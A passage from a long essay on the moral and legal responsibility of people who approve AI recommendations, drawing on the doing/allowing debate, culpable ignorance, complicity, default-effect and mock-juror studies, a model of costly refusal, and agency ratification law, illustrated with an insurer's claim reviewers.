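Woollard agrees that people can do harm through a machine without moving, but doubts that control and intention determine whether someone does harm or only allows it. Suppose a log is rolling towards my enemy and I leave it alone because I want him hurt. I could have stopped the log and I intended the injury, but I only allowed it. A driver who is too frightened to swerve doesn't intend harm but still does it, because people treat a car as an extension of its driver's body.

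No such understanding exists yet for driverless cars, and Woollard thinks people may have to settle by convention whose actions the car's movements count as. Convention could settle the same question for the insurer's software. If insurers, doctors and patients all came to regard the midnight list as the reviewer's own decisions, letting it run might count as denying the claims. For now, the insurer has a stronger connection to the software than the reviewer does, because it wrote the rule and can change it.

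A reviewer's earlier approval can also strengthen their duty to prevent the harm it would cause. Suppose a reviewer confirms the denial of a scan at noon, the software holds the letter until midnight, and at five o'clock the reviewer realises that the patient needs the scan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which someone has poisoned a teapot in the morning and can still warn the person who drinks from it every afternoon. Nathan Hanna argues that the poisoner must warn the victim even if they could save five strangers from drowning instead. The reviewer likewise owes more to this patient than to the patients on a colleague's list. A programmer who wrote a rule letting an agent delete files without asking has a similar duty to step in when the agent starts deleting the wrong ones.

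### The bathtub cases

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) argued that the difference between doing and allowing has no moral importance in itself. He compared two men who each stand to inherit if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones comes in meaning to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. Rachels thought Jones behaved no better than Smith. In the same way, a reviewer who wants a valid claim refused and waits for the refusal to take effect by default at midnight seems no better than one who presses "confirm".

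Bennett reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. On his account, roughly, a person does harm if most of the ways they could have behaved would have avoided it, and allows harm if most of those ways would have led to it. It is hard to see why the number of alternatives should matter morally. Bennett thought the difficulty of avoiding the harm matters instead. It is usually easy not to kill someone and often difficult to save them, which would explain why killing seems worse. Stopping a wrongful denial is about as easy as refusing to confirm one if each takes one click.

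Defenders of the distinction have several replies. Shelly Kagan points out that a factor can make no difference in one pair of cases and still matter in others. Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are equal. She thinks that if killing one of them would bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

Quinn's reply is the most useful for approvers. He took the doctrine to be about how much justification an act needs, not how much blame an unjustified act deserves. His example is that the police need less justification to enter a home than other citizens do, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad. He thought blame depends much more on motive and expected harm. If he is right, someone can accept the doctrine and still blame two reviewers equally for the same unjustified denial if one confirmed it and the other let it go out.

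The doctrine can still matter when a reviewer has a partial justification, such as a lack of time. Suppose the reviewer has time to study only 60 of the day's 120 claims. On a passive default, the reviewer can study those 60 but cannot prevent mistakes among the rest. On an active default, the unread claims would wait. Patients may suffer from the delay, but running out of time doesn't justify confirming 60 denials unread.

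Woollard's own defence of the doctrine does little to excuse a reviewer. She argues that people need some freedom to allow harm, because otherwise their bodies and belongings would be at everyone else's disposal. This explains why Bob may keep driving. But a reviewer has already agreed to spend the working day on these claims, and the money isn't theirs. A patient with a valid claim is also asking for something the insurer owes, not for a stranger's help. Foot accepted that a parent who lets a child starve may be a murderer. Like the parent's duty to feed the child, the reviewer's duty to read the list comes from a role, though it is far weaker.

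The distinction between doing and allowing does not separate an active default from an open choice. It may separate a passive default from both, but mostly when the reviewer had a good reason for not changing the list.

### Whose judgment it is

A chooser has to work out the options and find reasons for one of them, while an approver is given both. This difference is a separate objection to the claim that nothing else matters, and it applies to both active and passive defaults.

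Suppose a law clerk drafts a ruling that evicts a tenant. One judge reads the evidence, checks the cases the clerk relied on, looks for arguments the draft leaves out, and signs the draft without changing a word. Another judge signs it unread. The rulings are identical, and the tenant has to leave either way.

A judge who studies a clerk's draft ruling in a tenant's case before signing it has made the reasoning their own. They could explain it to the tenant and would have refused to sign if the evidence had pointed the other way, so it hardly matters that the clerk wrote it. A judge who signs the draft unread is still answerable for the ruling but has no reasons of their own to give for it. This judge has wronged the tenant even if the draft is correct, because the tenant was entitled to have a judge decide the case.

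A judge who writes a ruling without looking at the evidence makes the decision alone, but has judged the case no better than one who signs a clerk's draft unread. To compare approving with choosing fairly, we therefore have to compare people who examined the case equally well. An approver who studied the file, for example, should be compared with a chooser who also studied it.

Even a careful approver faces a risk that a chooser avoids. The clerk decided which arguments to include, and the judge may never think of one the clerk left out. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) warns that AI systems can make some paths look realistic while others drop out of view, so that following a recommended path looks like a meaningful choice. Ji is mainly concerned with large decisions such as careers, but a reviewer who sees only "pay" and "deny" may also fail to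 think of asking the patient's doctor for a missing test result. The screen's designers are responsible for leaving that option out, and the reviewer shares the responsibility if a competent reviewer would have thought of it anyway.

### Borrowed reasons

Most people get their reasons from someone else. Doctors learn from textbooks and colleagues which symptoms call for a scan, but we still consider their diagnoses their own. However, the analysts who echoed their agent's arguments show that being able to repeat a reason isn't enough to make it one's own. An approver should also have checked the reason against something other than the recommendation, and be prepared to change the decision if the reason turns out to be false.

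In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, the philosopher Babushkina imagines someone who will adopt an animal only if it is a dog. They cannot see the animal and have only an AI system's rating of how likely it is to be a dog. The system has a high reported success rate, but it recognises wolves by the snow in the background of their photographs. Babushkina argues that anyone who uses an AI output in a moral decision has a duty to evaluate it as a reason for acting. The system's rating explains why the person took the animal home, but it justifies doing so only if they had good grounds for trusting the system about animals like this one.

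Checking works best when the evidence supports one answer. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang describes "hard choices", in which each option is better in some respects, but neither is better overall and they are not equally good. A choice between careers can be like this. Chang thinks people may flip a coin when they simply don't know which option is better, but that the options in a hard choice never make this permissible.

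An approver who lets a pre-ticked box settle a hard choice does something close to flipping a coin. They can confirm that the recommended option is defensible, but so is the other one, and further checking won't show that the recommended one is better. Choosing without a recommendation has an advantage here because the person has to take a position, which an approver can avoid doing without noticing.

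### Bearing the weight of a decision

Some decisions may require more from the person making them than good reasons. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that people whom a judge sentences to life in prison, or whom an insurer refuses to cover for a life-saving treatment, deserve a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for their particular life. This is part of "recognition respect", the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents. A doctor or judge who only reports an AI's conclusion does not show this respect, even if every human expert would have reached the same conclusion. They must endorse it as their own judgment about this person.

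The judge who studied the clerk's draft seems to meet that standard, so Susienka's argument is an objection only to approval without endorsement. But Susienka doubts that adding a human who can override the AI will be enough in practice, because people under pressure to conform will seldom override it.

The argument is more convincing for a judge who faces the defendant than for a reviewer with 120 files, who might not feel the seriousness of any of them even without an AI. It also leaves open how much accuracy people should give up for recognition. A patient whose life depends on a scan might reasonably prefer a system that makes fewer mistakes to a reviewer who feels the seriousness of each case.

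### When ignorance is no excuse

The premise that the approver "knew, or should have known" what the recommendation proposed covers two kinds of reviewer whom we normally judge differently. One reads the file, sees that the patient needs the scan, and confirms the denial anyway. The other confirms the denial without opening the file.

The philosopher Holly Smith analysed ignorance of this kind in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In her example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen, which damages the baby's eyes. The doctor did not know about the danger, but would have known after reading a recent issue of a medical journal. Smith called the failure to read the journal a "benighting act", because it left the doctor unaware of the danger. She called giving the oxygen an "unwitting wrongful act".

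The careless reviewer's benighting act is leaving the file closed, and the unwitting wrongful act is confirming the denial. A reviewer who had time to read the file is to blame for leaving it closed, but it is less clear that confirming the denial adds to the blame. Suppose two reviewers each confirm a denial without reading the file, and only one of the files supports the denial. Both took the same risk, and only luck separates them. They are equally to blame if people deserve blame only for what they control, but if outcomes also count, the reviewer whose patient needed the scan deserves more.

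On either view, confirming a denial unread is usually less bad than knowingly refusing a valid claim. But a reviewer who avoids reading the file because they suspect the claim is valid may act just as badly as one who reads it and refuses anyway. The equivalence argument therefore fails if it compares an ignorant approver with a knowing chooser. It is stronger if both are ignorant, since a reviewer who ticks an empty "deny" box without reading the file has failed in the same way as one who confirms a denial unread.

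### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

In philosophy, tracing means explaining someone's blame for a later act by pointing to an earlier one. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly by the time of the crash, but is to blame for having chosen to drink and then drive.

Suppose a reviewer took a job that requires 120 decisions a day, or about four minutes each, knowing that a complicated file takes 15 minutes to read. Some months later they confirm a wrongful denial that nobody could have spotted in four minutes. They could not have known better at the time, but they might still be to blame because they had agreed to work in a way that would predictably lead them to approve denials without properly checking them.

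Tracing fails if the reviewer could not have foreseen the problem, for example because the insurer advertised a job with 40 claims a day and later tripled the number. It also fails if accepting the job was not wrong. The reviewer may have had no reasonable alternative, or may have expected to catch more errors than whoever would have taken the job instead. And it fails if the earlier choice made no difference. If the crucial test result was missing from the file, a reviewer with all day to read it would have made the same mistake.

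Philosophers disagree about how much a person must have foreseen. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas describes Jeff, who as a teenager sets out to become a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular. Years later, he lays off employees very insensitively and doesn't notice how badly he is behaving. Vargas argues that the teenager could not have foreseen this. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that Jeff only needed to foresee that he would treat people badly in some way. The reviewer's case is easier than Jeff's, because anyone who accepts an impossible quota can foresee wrongful denials in general, though not this patient's.

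Gideon Rosen argues that we can seldom be confident in blaming anybody. He starts from the premise that ignorant acts are blameworthy only because of earlier blameworthy acts. If so, the person must at some point have done something they knew to be wrong. People rarely do that, and it is even rarer for anyone else to be sure that they did. Other philosophers reject his premise and hold that not caring enough to look is blameworthy in itself.

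The reviewer's blame can be traced to choices they make after taking the job. After a week, they know they are approving denials they cannot check. From then on, they choose every morning whether to carry on, leave some claims undecided or tell the insurer that the pace is impossible.

Babushkina suggests that people who rely on AI may be to blame for what they no longer know, because they remain free and can get the relevant information. She makes an exception for people who were deceived or forced. The exception should also cover approvers who have no time to open the file, or no access to it, since in practice they can't get the information. In such cases the blame can often be traced instead to the manager who set the pace and could foresee the result.

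### Whether influence excuses

A default's influence alone can't shift blame from the approver to whoever designed it, because every decision has outside causes. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, point out that laws which threaten punishment make sense only if outside factors influence what people do. They hold people responsible for what they do under normal conditions, but describe a legal criterion that can excuse someone who broke a rule under exceptional pressure from exceptional circumstances. A pace of 1.2 seconds per case might count as exceptional, though a ticked box does not.

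Influence that people don't notice is harder to assess. Yashar Saghai, in *Salvaging the Concept of Nudge* (2013), argues that an influence preserves freedom of choice only if the person can easily resist it. They must be able to notice the pressure and stop themselves from responding to it. Saghai uses this test to define a nudge, but it also helps in deciding how much to blame someone who gave in to one.

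A reviewer who can see a ticked box and untick it may still be unable to tell that the tick has changed how they weigh the evidence. In a close case, it seems fair to blame them somewhat less for this reason. The excuse is much weaker if the file plainly supports the scan, because a slight change in how they weigh the evidence would not hide the answer. It is also weaker if the insurer has warned its reviewers about automation bias and given them time to guard against it.

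The plea also relies on the mistaken idea that blame is a fixed sum, so that any blame the designer deserves reduces the approver's share. Alex Kaiserman calls this the "pie fallacy" in *Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'* (2021). If a man pays someone to commit a murder, the client's guilt does not reduce the killer's. Compensation does work this way. If a court awards a patient $30,000, every dollar the insurer pays reduces what the reviewer owes by a dollar.

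If an insurer pre-ticks "deny" on expensive scans to save money and a reviewer knowingly confirms a wrongful denial, both may be fully to blame. The insurer's conduct can reduce the reviewer's blame, but only by affecting what the reviewer could do or know. The reviewer would be less to blame if the insurer had hidden the doctor's letter, for example, but not merely because the insurer had a bad motive for pre-ticking "deny".

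### Taking part in someone else's wrong

Theories of complicity explain how people can be to blame for their part in a wrong that others lead. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many airmen took part that the absence of any one would have made no real difference. Kutz argues that each was still accountable for the destruction because each intentionally took part in a joint effort to bring it about. A reviewer who knowingly helps an insurer refuse valid claims is likewise accountable, even if a colleague would have confirmed the same denials, but one who reasonably believes that the insurer handles claims honestly has not joined such a scheme.

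Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin set a lower bar for complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), arguing that knowingly contributing to another's wrong can be enough. The degree of blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the person is for contributing, how much they contribute and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. An approver on an active default contributes a great deal, because nothing happens unless they click, but may not share the insurer's purpose at all.

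Lepora and Goodin also hold that complicity is sometimes justified. Aid workers may have to cooperate with armed groups to treat the sick in a refugee camp. Similarly, a reviewer who stops several wrongful denials a day might be right to stay in the job, even though they remain complicit in the denials they knowingly let through.

But a person can be complicit only if somebody else has done wrong. Suppose the insurer tested its system carefully and gave its reviewers enough time, but the AI misread a test result. If the reviewer then confirms the denial without opening the file, nobody else has done wrong, so the reviewer is not complicit and is the only person to blame.

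## Who feels responsible, who is blamed, and why refusing is costly

The guilt approvers feel and the blame they receive may not match the blame they deserve, but both affect what they do. Someone who expects blame for refusing a recommendation has a reason to accept it, even if they think it is wrong.

### Omission bias

People tend to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave 57 students a story about John, a tennis player who faces a much stronger opponent, Ivan, in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that the house salad dressing contains cayenne pepper, to which Ivan is allergic. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it himself and John says nothing. Either way, Ivan gets a stomach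 ache and John wins the match.

John hopes for the same result in both endings, but 65% of the students rated his silence less immoral than his recommendation. In a second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or keeps quiet, 68% rated the silence less immoral. Most students who rated John's silence less immoral in the tennis story also thought he did more to cause the stomach ache by speaking.

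Spranca and colleagues call this a bias because they think acts and omissions are morally equivalent when the intention and outcome are the same. Defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing would disagree. Some students might also have assumed that John was more determined to win if he spoke up. In a second experiment, John was about to recommend the dressing when Ivan ordered it. Of the 33 students who saw his intention as the same in both endings, only ten rated the recommendation worse. The bias therefore seems weaker when the intentions are clearly the same, although other changes to the questions may also have reduced it.

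Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the first experiment with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending to each story. Participants again rated the acts as more immoral than the omissions, with a moderate effect (d ≈ 0.46). They also saw the acts as more intentional, so part of the difference may come from a reasonable guess about what the person wanted.

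Neither study involved approving a recommendation. If the bias extends to approvals, people would judge a reviewer more harshly for pressing "confirm" than for ignoring the midnight list, because only pressing "confirm" is an action.

People may take advantage of such leniency. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban argue in *The omission strategy* (2011) that people prefer omissions partly because of how others judge them. In their experiment, which Gärtner and Sandberg describe, participants divided money and could let a selfish split take effect by doing nothing. They did so more often when another person could punish them, even though a better option was available.

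### The same default with and without a click

Gärtner and Sandberg tested whether people are more selfish when they can be selfish by doing nothing. Accepting a passive default usually takes less effort than accepting an active one, and people may also accept a passive default because they didn't notice it or ran out of time. The researchers kept these factors as equal as possible, so that the main difference was whether accepting the default required a click.

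In the first experiment, 400 people in a Copenhagen laboratory divided money with strangers. In the opening round, they could keep 90 kroner and give the other person 10, or have both receive 70. The software pre-ticked one of the two options at random. Half the participants had to press a button to confirm the ticked option, while the other half could accept it by letting a 40-second timer run out.

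When the selfish option was already ticked, 43.8% of the people who had to click chose it, compared with 46.7% of those who could wait. That round alone could have missed an effect of up to 17 percentage points. Across all 14 rounds combined, the estimated difference was 0.4 points (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 6.4).

The ticked box had little influence on these participants, and a click may matter only when the default is strong. Gärtner and Sandberg therefore ran two online experiments with a stronger default. Participants read that they would receive $1.05 and another worker would receive $0.05, and that they could confirm this or switch to $0.70 each. A third group chose between the same two splits with no default. The last experiment cut the time limit from 40 seconds to 20, in case a long wait made people too uncomfortable to stay passive.

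| Share choosing the selfish split | No default | Active default | Passive default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment (453 people) | 33.8% | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| Third experiment (448 people) | 35.6% | 45.6% | 48.0% |

The default clearly increased selfishness in the second experiment, and probably did so in the third (p = 0.08). Whether people had to click made no significant difference in either experiment. About one in ten of those who chose the selfish split under the passive default let the timer run out, and the rest clicked although they didn't need to.

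These results suggest that an insurer can't expect reviewers to become more careful just because it replaces the midnight list with confirm buttons. The buttons could still help in other ways, since a claim nobody opens would wait instead of being denied. Gärtner and Sandberg deliberately removed this advantage by making sure participants knew about each choice and had time to make it.

The wording of the default seems to have mattered more than the click. A pre-ticked box had little effect on what people chose, but many chose differently when a payment was described as already theirs, although the two experiments also differed in other ways. A list headed "pending denials" is closer to the second default because it presents each claim as already refused.

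The experiments involved small sums of money, which the participants kept for themselves. They measured choices, not guilt or blame, and they don't show how people behave when a patient's health is at stake. Gärtner and Sandberg say that other people might still judge active and passive choices differently. In one study they cite, people punished a selfish split less often when it was already in place than when someone had to switch to it.

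### How responsible people feel

A person may feel less responsible for a decision if an AI system has already ruled out the alternatives. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people who monitored a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten flights, each of which ran into a problem such as bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. Participants had seven seconds to pick an available action or reject them all.

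In the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, so every participant experienced at least one. They then rated their own responsibility on a seven-point scale.

People with only one action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. The single-action group also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had understood the situation less well. These two judgments correspond roughly to the control and knowledge conditions for moral responsibility.

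This group's position was the closest to an approver's. They could accept the one action the AI had left or reject it, and rejecting it would not save the drone. They rejected it in only 22 of 700 decisions. They also chose the correct action more often than the other groups in the first nine flights, as expected, because the AI had removed every wrong one. The same design made people feel least responsible for their decisions.

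People in the single-action group felt less responsible themselves, but all four groups rated the developer's responsibility about the same. The findings about the AI are less clear, because the paper's abstract reports no change in how responsible people thought it was, while the results section reports a significant difference between the single-action and six-action groups.

People's sense of responsibility did not reliably reflect how much control they had. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, yet people who had two or more actions available felt more responsible than people who had one. A deployer could exploit this by adding a useless second button, which might make operators feel more responsible without giving them more control. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that they should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight.

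A claims reviewer can always choose "pay" or "deny", so they might feel fully responsible even without enough time to tell which is right. This is a conjecture, because the drone experiment tested greyed-out options, not pre-ticked ones. Its participants were also beginners, and no real drones crashed.

### Punishing people who followed advice

Other people's reactions may depend on whether the approver followed advice. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, measured this with real money. They first had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some received written advice from GPT-4 or a person to be selfish or generous, and others received none.

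A separate group of 633 Americans then decided how much to punish people for these choices. Each evaluator could spend up to 20 of their own points per decision, and every point spent took three from the person they were judging. Because punishing someone cost the evaluator money, it is better evidence of disapproval than a rating alone.

With no advice, evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points to punish a selfish choice, which took about 16 points from the selfish person. They spent 4.34 if the person had followed selfish advice and 6.12 if the person had ignored generous advice. These effects are small, and following selfish advice reduced the punishment by only about a fifth. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no significant difference.

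Evaluators also spent slightly more punishing generous people who had rejected selfish advice than generous people who had received no advice (about 2.2 points versus 1.9). This suggests that people are punished slightly simply for going against advice, even when rejecting it was the better choice.

Leib and colleagues also asked the evaluators to divide responsibility between the person and the adviser on a scale from 0 (all the person's) to 100 (all the adviser's). For selfish people who followed selfish advice, the average was 38 if the adviser was human and 36 if it was an AI. The evaluators put most of the responsibility on the person who decided, but gave the AI nearly as much as a human adviser. The scale treated responsibility as a fixed sum (the pie fallacy), so it can't show whether the evaluators thought both were fully to blame.

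The advice in this experiment was only a suggestion, and no option was pre-selected. The evaluators knew what kind of advice each person had received but did not read the advice itself. More persuasive advice might have excused people more.

### Mock jurors and doctors

Doctors who use AI have to consider how a jury would judge their decisions, as well as their own consciences. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor's treatment decision harmed a patient. The stories differed in whether an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard care and whether the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation.

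Tobia and colleagues found that when an AI recommended standard care, doctors who followed the advice faced less risk of liability than doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce the risk. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* reports a later replication with American laypeople and similar results among German physicians. Both groups saw a decision as more reasonable if it was standard care and if the AI had recommended it. A doctor who rejects a nonstandard recommendation and gives standard care has only the first of these factors in their favor.

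The German physicians judged the doctor in the story more leniently than the laypeople did, but the AI's recommendation influenced their judgments more. Colleagues may therefore judge someone who has overruled an AI at least as harshly as a jury would.

In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 people read about malpractice cases involving radiologists, including one who missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers varied what participants learned about an AI system that had examined the same scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for that case.

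| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often its "no bleed" results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Compared with the version without AI, the share of participants who sided against the radiologist was nearly 20 percentage points higher when the radiologist had disagreed with an AI that was right. It was only about six points lower when the radiologist had agreed with an AI that was wrong, unless participants also learned how often the AI makes this kind of mistake.

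Participants knew how the case ended, unlike a radiologist reading the scan. A radiologist who correctly ignores a false alarm also never faces a lawsuit over it. Jurors therefore see only the overrides that went wrong, though many others may have been correct, and can easily conclude that ignoring the AI was reckless.

The way a hospital organises the work also affects how jurors see a mistake. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment by the same research group, in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if they read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if the radiologist read it both before and after.

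The second radiologist had reached a judgment before the AI could influence it, so participants may have seen the disagreement as considered rather than careless. They may also just have given credit for the extra effort of looking twice. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

All of these studies used short written cases, and most real malpractice cases settle out of court, so the percentages are not the odds of losing a lawsuit. Doctors can still fear a lawsuit without knowing the exact odds. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, doctors who used AI to look for weak spots in the brain's blood vessels said legal concerns made it hard not to follow up on what the AI flagged. Psychiatrists and other physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*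 were also wary of the legal risk when their own assessment differed from the AI's.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which blame for a failure falls on the nearest human, who had little control over the system that failed. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the human operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

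One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, and they made mistakes that put the aircraft into a stall. Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on those mistakes and gave too little attention to how automation had shaped the situation, including by leaving pilots with less practice at flying manually.

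An approver can end up in the same position. A reviewer with 1.2 seconds for each denial has almost no control over the decision, but if a patient asks who refused the scan, they will get that reviewer's name. The insurer can then describe the denial as one employee's error.

The juror studies show that an AI's recommendation can increase the blame on a human whose own mistake stays the same. They are not direct evidence of a moral crumple zone, because the radiologists in them were free to examine the scan properly and so had real control. Participants also judged the radiologist's liability without being asked to compare it with that of the hospital or the company that made the AI.

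Elish's idea applies only when an operator takes more blame than is warranted by what they could have done or known. To establish that, someone has to look at how the deployer set up the job.

### A model of costly refusal

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), the economists McLaughlin and Spiess built a mathematical model of someone who suffers more from a mistake when it goes against a recommendation. The model shows exactly when that person will follow advice they think is wrong.

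Suppose the AI recommends denying a scan. The reviewer reads the file, treats the recommendation as evidence, and estimates a probability *p* that the patient needs the scan. Paying for a scan the patient doesn't need causes a loss of *a*, and denying one the patient does need causes a loss of *b*. These are the losses that ought to matter, such as wasted money and harm to the patient.

The expected cost of a decision is the cost of the mistake times its probability. It is *p* × *b* for denying and (1 − *p*) × *a* for paying. Denying is therefore the better decision only if

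*p* × *b* < (1 − *p*) × *a*, which means that *p* < *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Now add a personal penalty, Δ, which the reviewer suffers only if they reject the recommendation to deny and the scan turns out to be unnecessary. The penalty might be an audit or a reprimand. For the reviewer, the expected cost of paying rises to (1 − *p*) × (*a* + Δ), while the expected cost of denying stays the same. The reviewer will now deny the claim if

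*p* < (*a* + Δ) / (*a* + *b* + Δ).

This threshold is higher than the first whenever Δ is above zero. If *p* lies between the two thresholds, the reviewer believes the insurer should pay but denies the claim anyway.

For example, let an unnecessary scan cost 1 unit and a wrongful denial cost 4, and let the penalty be 7.

| Decision | Cost if the patient needs the scan | Cost if the patient doesn't need it |
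|---|---|---|
| Confirm the denial | 4 | 0 |
| Pay, with no penalty | 0 | 1 |
| Pay against the recommendation, with the penalty | 0 | 1 + 7 = 8 |

Without the penalty, the reviewer should deny the scan only if the chance that the patient needs it is below 20%. The penalty raises that threshold to about 67%.

Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the patient needs the scan. Denying has an expected loss of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and paying has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so paying is better. But the penalty raises the reviewer's own expected loss from paying to 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. This is more than 2.4, so the reviewer confirms the denial even though they think the patient probably needs the scan.

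The problem comes from penalising only one kind of mistake. If the insurer added the same penalty of 7 to wrongful denials, each would cost the reviewer 11, and the threshold would fall to 8/19, or about 42%. The reviewer in the example would then pay the claim.

McLaughlin and Spiess expect real penalties to be unequal. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer, but one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a lawsuit. In Bernstein's study, half of the participants sided against a radiologist who missed a bleed when the AI had missed it too, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. If losing a lawsuit costs the same in both cases, and participants' views are a rough guide to verdicts, the expected cost of a missed bleed is about 50% higher when the radiologist has gone against the AI.

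An insurer has reasons to make the penalties unequal. It notices payments because they cost money, but a patient who accepts a wrongful denial may never complain. A company that audits only the reviewers who overrule its AI would create the penalty in the example without telling anyone to deny valid claims.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion can have the same effect as a penalty from an employer or a court if people treat the recommendation as their reference point. A reviewer who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong then feels the result as a loss compared with accepting the recommendation.

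In the model, a larger penalty makes reviewers follow recommendations at least as often, and their decisions stay as good or get worse. With a large enough penalty, they refuse only when they are certain. The recommendation can then do more harm than good, because what reviewers learned from the file no longer affects the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess find that the designer can reduce the harm by having the system make no recommendation when its confidence is low, so that reviewers face no penalty in those cases.

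The model assumes that people weigh probabilities and downsides consistently, but a tired reviewer with 120 claims doesn't. It also leaves out the satisfaction of helping a patient and the fear of blame for approving something harmful, either of which could make reviewers more likely to reject the AI's recommendation. So it can't predict how many wrongful denials a real insurer's reviewers would confirm. It does show that reviewers who read every file and disagree with the AI may still approve most of what it recommends, so a high approval rate doesn't have to come from inattention or trust in the AI.

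### When advice becomes a default

The penalty can apply even when both boxes on the screen are empty. If the insurer also adds a penalty of 7 for wrongful denials when the AI has recommended paying, the reviewer will then deny the claim only if *p* is below 1/12, or about 8%. Reviewers will therefore follow the AI's recommendation, whether it is to pay or to deny, whenever they put the chance that the patient needs the scan between 8% and 67%.

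This holds even if the recommendation gives the reviewer no new information about the patient. Suppose a fault made the software recommend "pay" or "deny" at random, and the reviewer knew this but the auditors did not. The reviewer would have no reason to change their estimate of *p*, but would still follow the recommendation on every claim in that range, because the auditors would punish mistakes made by overriding it.

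When a reviewer fears being blamed for rejecting an AI's recommendation, the recommendation becomes a default, even if it was offered only as advice. Leaving both boxes empty would remove the effect of a pre-ticked answer, but the reviewer would still have to worry about the audit.

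## Ratification and the approval of tainted advice in law

Courts had to judge people who approved other people's work long before anyone approved an AI's recommendation. For example, an employer might accept a deal that an employee had made without permission, or a manager might dismiss someone on the word of a supervisor with a grudge. Judges have had to decide what such an approver needs to know and who is responsible for the faults in what they approved.

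### Adopting an act after it has happened

Suppose an office assistant signs a photocopier lease in the company's name without permission, and the dealer has no good reason to think the assistant had it. The company can refuse the lease. But if the owner reads it and tells the dealer to go ahead, the company owes the rent as if it had authorised the lease from the start.

This is called ratification. A person ratifies an act by accepting it as their own after someone else has done it on their behalf without authority. US courts often take the rules from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law for judges and lawyers. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the agent, agrees to act for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. In the example, the company is the principal,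 the assistant is the agent, and the dealer is the third party.

Sections 4.01 to 4.08 of the Restatement cover ratification. In *Ratification*, Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains such rules as a compromise between binding principals only to what they have really accepted and being fair to third parties. The power to accept later is unfair to the third party because the owner can wait to see whether photocopier prices rise before deciding whether to accept the deal, while the dealer, who thinks it is done, turns other customers away.

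The first requirement is that somebody acted, or claimed to act, on the principal's behalf. In 2011 Flemming Kristensen received an unwanted text message offering a loan. AC Referral had sent it, in breach of US telephone law, to find customers for a marketing company, Click Media. Click Media supplied customers to another marketing company, which supplied three payday lenders. Kristensen sued all five companies, arguing that they had ratified the texts by accepting the benefits. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc*, Judge Ikuta (2018) held for a federal appeals court that the second marketing company and the three lenders could not have ratified the texts, because AC Referral had no contract with them, had never heard of them and had not claimed to act for them.

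### Knowing the facts, or choosing not to

A principal must also know the material facts. If the assistant hid a page of the lease that doubles the rent in the second year, the owner's "go ahead" does not bind the company.

There is an exception for principals who know they lack the facts and accept anyway. The Restatement gives the example of a principal who knows that a chandelier came out of an old building and approves its purchase without inspecting it. That principal takes the risk that the chandelier needs expensive rewiring. A court can infer that a principal took such a risk if they knew something that would have led a reasonable person to investigate, but went ahead without investigating.

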